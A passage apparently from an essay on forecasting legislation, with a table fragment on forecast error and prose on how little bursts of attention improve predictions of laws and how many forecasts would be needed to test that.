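| Law, base rate 5%, bursts nearly constant | 0.0475 | 0.0473 | Less than 1% |
| Hearing, base rate 60% | 0.240 | 0.203 | 16% |

In the first row, a burst nearly triples the chance of a law but reduces the forecast error by only 4 percent. Most of the error comes from not knowing which few periods will end in a law, and a burst narrows that down only slightly.

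An improvement this small is hard to distinguish from luck. With these inputs, researchers would need roughly 750 independent forecasts of laws to detect it with reasonable confidence, compared with about 80 forecasts of hearings. Making one forecast a year for fifty technologies over fifteen years would give 750. But those forecasts would not be fully independent, because many of the bills would be waiting for the same divided Congress, so researchers would need more than 750.

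Researchers could get an answer sooner by running the test on old newspapers, hearings and rules. They would have to set the threshold for a burst using one period and test it on a later one, as Nay did with bills. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the definition until it matched the laws they already knew about.
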